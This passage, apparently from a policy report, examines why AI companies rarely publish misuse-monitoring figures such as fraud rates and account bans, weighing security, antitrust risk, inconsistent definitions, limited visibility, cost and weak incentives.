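Companies have also become more open about security when asked. Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protect model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protections. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the index, which led some companies to publish new information. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.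 These disclosures describe procedures rather than findings, but they show that a company can say something useful about security without giving attackers much help.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and sharing information can be part of an illegal agreement. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, gives the example of Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers. The US Department of Justice alleged that Agri Stats had circulated sensitive information that helped the producers raise prices and cut output. The department and Agri Stats have since settled.

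Companies that want to share safety information have little official guidance on what antitrust law allows. In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the very end of its term. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the two agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance they should issue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* put a similar question to antitrust experts, whose suggestions included bringing back "safe harbors", descriptions of conduct that the agencies will not normally challenge.

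An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the possibility of legal action alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. There is some evidence of this. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that companies sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum were unsure how much the law allowed. It also mentions that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models, perhaps because of antitrust concerns.

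*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay published on 12 September 2026, and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him the same day.

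The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts in November how antitrust law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers don't show what antitrust lawyers in general think.

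Government officials have been less sympathetic. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the exemption would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competition.

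The lawsuit and the Chamber's question both concern a slowdown or cooperation on safety in general, not a company publishing its own monitoring findings. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs don't even object to a company slowing its own work for safety, as long as it decides alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

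A company that independently publishes its fraud rate has not agreed on anything with its competitors. A public statement can still create legal risk, since the plaintiffs in the lawsuit treat the essay and the replies to it as an agreement. But it is hard to see how publishing last year's fraud rate could invite rivals to raise prices or delay a product. The risk might be slightly greater if several companies agreed on what to publish and when.

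Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than companies fear, even to private sharing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. The Forum's six members have been sharing some information since 2025 under an agreement their lawyers helped design. Antitrust law may explain why that agreement took a year to prepare and why its scope is narrow, but it can't explain why a company publishes nothing.

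### No common definitions

If two companies define fraud differently, the more careful one may look worse. Suppose one counts only messages that ask a stranger for money, while the other also counts fake reviews and false job applications. Even with identical users, the second company will report a higher rate. It may decide to wait to publish its rate until every company has to use the same definition.

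Participants in NIST's workshops complained that monitoring has few agreed standards and that it is often unclear what to measure. Pratt and Tanjaya heard about "finger-pointing" between organisations, because nobody has settled which one should collect the information. They also note that AI has no equivalent of the US government's system for studying a sample of road accidents reported to the police, or of Cifas, which runs a large British database of fraud cases. An organisation like this could set the categories and check that every company applied them the same way.

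Common definitions would make the figures more useful, but a company can publish its own figures without them by explaining what it counted. OpenAI and Anthropic did this when they estimated how many conversations showed signs of distress or might distort a user's beliefs. If a company keeps its definition the same, readers can see whether its rate is rising or falling, even if they can't compare it with other companies' rates.

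Companies also seem less troubled by poor standards when the results make them look good. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published results from tests of their models' abilities, but none of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can get a misleadingly high score.

### Limited visibility

Developers can't report misuse they don't see. This particularly affects companies that supply AI to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, and developers of open-weight models. One participant in NIST's workshops said open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Sometimes even the business customer doesn't know how its employees use AI, because they use it at work through personal accounts.

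This is the best documented explanation, and it applies to totals as much as to raw data. It also accounts for some differences between companies. IBM, which sells an open-weight model to businesses, has less to report than OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users.

But limited visibility doesn't explain the silence of companies that run chatbots themselves, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Each could publish figures for its chatbot and state that they exclude other uses of its models. The explanation is especially weak for Google, which has a great deal of information about how people use Gemini.

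AI developers may be able to monitor even less of their models' use as more business customers insist on keeping their data private. A developer could then publish accurate figures that cover a shrinking share of use. It would need to report how large that share was, or readers might think misuse had fallen when the developer was only seeing less of it.

### Cost

Monitoring costs money, and participants in NIST's workshops said qualified staff can be hard to find. One said customers will not pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they want it. Another complained that getting approval for a simple study involving people can take months. One of the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

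Most of these remarks concern the cost of monitoring itself, which large developers already pay. Anthropic has to record which accounts it bans in order to ban them, so counting them takes very little work. Checking the figures and deciding how to explain them also takes some time, but that is a small job for a company of its size.

Rates take more work to produce. In the earlier example, a classifier raised about 1,090 flags in a million conversations and caught 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, checking all of them takes about 18 hours. The company then knows there were at least 90 harmful conversations, but not how many the classifier missed.

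Finding the other ten is much harder because they are among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. One person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read the whole million at the same speed. AI models can read them much faster, as Anthropic showed by running Clio on a million conversations, but people would still have to check how often the models were wrong.

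Cost is therefore a reasonable excuse for not publishing a precise rate, especially for a small company, but a poor one for not publishing a count or a minimum estimate. Cost also doesn't explain the differences in how much companies disclose. Writer is far smaller than Google or Meta, but it answered many more of the index's questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have already paid for studies of about a million messages or conversations each, so they could probably afford one on fraud.

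### Little reward for disclosing

A company that publishes its findings bears most of the downsides, while others get much of the benefit. If OpenAI publishes a high fraud rate, banks can prepare for more scams and regulators can write better rules, but OpenAI may get only bad publicity. One participant in NIST's workshops mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and another said that some organisations have reason to hide information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them.

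The first company to publish is especially likely to look worse than its competitors. If Anthropic alone reported that 3 in every 100,000 conversations involved fraud, some readers would conclude that Claude had a fraud problem and that Gemini didn't. If every company published a rate, Anthropic's might look quite good. Companies could therefore all prefer everyone publishing to no one publishing, and still each wait for another to start.

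This explanation fits much of what companies do publish. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting user feedback to improve their models. Threat reports make a company look vigilant and can draw attention to its competitors' misconduct. Studies of how people use a chatbot at work show potential customers what they could do with it. Even OpenAI's estimates of distress appeared in an article about how the company had improved ChatGPT's responses.

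A company rarely has good news to publish alongside a fraud rate. It might publish the rate after halving fraud, but it would have to reveal how common fraud had been. A count of bans is easier to present favourably, because a large number can suggest strict enforcement as well as widespread abuse.

The weakness of this explanation is that one can say of almost any finding that the company published it to improve its reputation. Still, some disclosures are hard to explain this way. Anthropic gained little obvious advantage from admitting that its monitoring tools had flagged harmless conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, or from reporting that it had overturned 42,000 bans in six months. Some of its staff may believe that outsiders should have this information.

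Wan and colleagues call the differences between companies a matter of "organizational choice". This is accurate, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to publish its bans and Google did not. The reasons could include the beliefs of senior managers, the influence of each company's lawyers, or the importance of AI to the rest of its business. Nobody outside the companies has good evidence on which matters most.

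The evidence that companies respond to requests is better. For the 2024 index, the researchers asked each company for a report instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Many of those disclosures had nothing to do with monitoring, and companies that agree to write a report may be unusually willing to share. But a point on an academic index is a small reward, and it was apparently enough to get them to publish information they had kept private. Large business customers could offer a bigger reward by asking for misuse rates before they sign a contract.
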